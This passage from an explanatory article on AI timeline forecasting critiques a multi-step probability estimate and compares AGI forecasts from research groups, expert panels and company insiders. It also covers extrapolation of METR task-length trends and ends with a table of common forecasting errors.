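| Enormous growth in the production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
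| All ten | 0.4% |

Their target is much stricter than transformative AI as defined here. AI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. Cheap but uneven AGI would not meet this target, nor would superhuman AGI that cost too much to run.

Missing ideas account for very little of the low result. Raising the algorithm step from 60% to 100% would lift the final answer only to about 0.7%. The illustrative inputs give an 86% chance that every missing breakthrough has arrived by the end of 2042. That is higher than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 60%, but the difference is far too small to explain the low result. Most of it comes from the other nine steps, above all the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and they expected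 hardware to improve by a factor of at most about 100 within fifteen years.

Critics object that the list treats every step as necessary, when many can make up for one another. Very capable AI might manage with clumsy robots, and an efficient algorithm would need fewer chips. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. If the quantities are independent and have symmetrical distributions, that gives about 3%, when the right answer is 50%.

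The second criticism is that the steps are linked. If ten steps each have a 50% chance and always succeed or fail together, the chance that all succeed is 50%, but multiplying the ten figures gives about 0.1%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They replied that their steps are generic and assume no particular algorithm or timetable. Their one firm technical commitment is that AGI by 2043 would run on transistors made in expensive factories, which is hard to dispute. They also said that their figures account for links between the steps, because each figure assumes success at the earlier ones. They expect a world on the way to AGI to build power plants and chip factories much faster than today, but also to face a higher risk of war and regulation. The derailment steps cover only events bad enough to push AGI past 2043. For example, they put the chance of a severe depression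 at 10% and assumed that half of such depressions would cause that much delay.

The reply is right that a product of properly conditional probabilities is exact however strongly the steps are linked, but those probabilities are hard to estimate. If AGI is cheap enough to run for $25 an hour, it probably needs much less computing power than expected, and the paper says manufacturing is easy if those needs are small. The 46% for chips and power may not fully reflect that. A forecaster would need to put about 80% on every step to get above 10% overall, and few people are willing to write down so many high numbers in a row, even when success on the earlier steps justifies them.

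The reply on alternative routes is weaker. The steps may all be necessary under the contest's definition, but AI could transform the economy through research and office work long before anyone had cheap robots. People who count breakthroughs make the same mistake if they assume that every gap on their list has to close and that each one needs a separate idea.

### Comparing forecasts of different events

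A forecast's date can depend more on how the event is defined than on the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same question changed the answers by ten to fifteen years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes between the arrival of a system with given abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome.

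The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown.

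These abilities may come some time before a transformed economy, so the fairest comparison allows less than two years for engineering. With one year, the illustrative forecast gives 30% by the end of 2027, all of it from the no-breakthrough route, so changing the rate at which breakthroughs arrive wouldn't raise it. To agree with the middle of the AI Futures range, someone would have to give the no-breakthrough route a probability of about 50% and expect it to take no more than a year.

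Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Much of the data comes from one company, Anthropic. One method extends Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research is automated, another extends the speed-ups that its staff report, and the most detailed keeps only simulations that match METR's estimate for Anthropic. An error in that evidence could shift several of the results together, so their agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it appears. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

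Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses an easier target. He defines "minimal AGI" as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026 he raised his chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and the three-to-six-year gap still holds, full AGI follows between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. That range is close to the illustrative median, although the 65% figure makes Legg's forecast sound much earlier.

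A large panel of outside experts seems to disagree sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before the end of 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

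People often quote the 2050 median without its condition. Multiplying by the 80% puts the expert chance at about 20% by the end of 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median is closer to 2057. The illustrative forecast gives 77% for transformative AI by the end of 2039. No arrival rate could lower that to the experts' 20%, because the no-breakthrough route would still contribute 30% even if breakthroughs stopped altogether.

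However, the same panel also answered a question that fits transformative AI better, about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank among past technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that the effect would be on the level of electricity, 24% agriculture and 11% the rise of humans. The industrial revolution probably belongs somewhere between electricity and agriculture, so the panel's chance of transformative AI by 2040 lies between 35% (agriculture or above) and 70% (electricity or above). That is still below 79%, but much closer to it than the panel's AGI forecast. Toby Ord's median of 2038 for a stricter target falls between the panel's dates and the company insiders'.

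### Extending the trend in task length

Forecasters who extrapolate a capability trend usually use METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By July 2026 the best models had time horizons of roughly 12 to 24 hours.

To get a date, the forecaster has to choose a target horizon and a doubling time. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in July. If it doubles every four months, it reaches a month of full-time work in the summer of 2027 and a year of work in late 2028. With the older doubling time of seven months, those dates become mid-2028 and the summer of 2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the choice of target a huge weakness of their earlier method, because there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to full automation of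 coding. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up.

The measurements also have problems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look like equal steps on the graph. For 29% of the tasks, the length was an expert's estimate because there was no valid human timing. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially.

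Wiblin adds that the people METR timed were new to the software. Someone who works on it every day might need only a tenth of the time, and a horizon measured against such a person would lag by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the current pace. Reliability also matters. By METR's rule of thumb, an AI that succeeds at half of its attempts on tasks of a given length always completes about a third of those tasks and never completes another third, however many times it tries.

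### Whose forecasts have done best

Few forecasts of AGI have come due, so the best available way to decide whom to believe is to check short-term predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

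The panel shows the same tendency. Its experts and superforecasters expected the longest task AI could do with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. In May, during the survey, METR added a model that was already at three hours and six minutes.

A scenario can also overestimate the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. These results are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier and to treat the fastest scenarios with some caution. They are weaker evidence about missing breakthroughs, because we would expect eighteen months of steady progress both if nothing is missing and if progress will meet an obstacle a little later.

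### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the no-breakthrough route | With the rate set to zero, the chance of success is zero at every date |
| Using the average count instead of the spread | The chance for 2030 is lower than the chance that nothing is missing |
| Counting past techniques but future problems | Past entries are named methods, and future entries are abilities |
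| Gaining false precision from fine counting | Splitting every entry in two narrows the range of dates |
| Counting AI's help twice | The rate comes from the past two years and still gets a multiplier |
| Letting the rate grow forever | Even the longest list is almost certain to be complete by 2040 |
| Comparing different events | One forecast has a condition or a target that the other lacks |
| Choosing inputs to fit a date | The inputs change from year to year, but the median doesn't |
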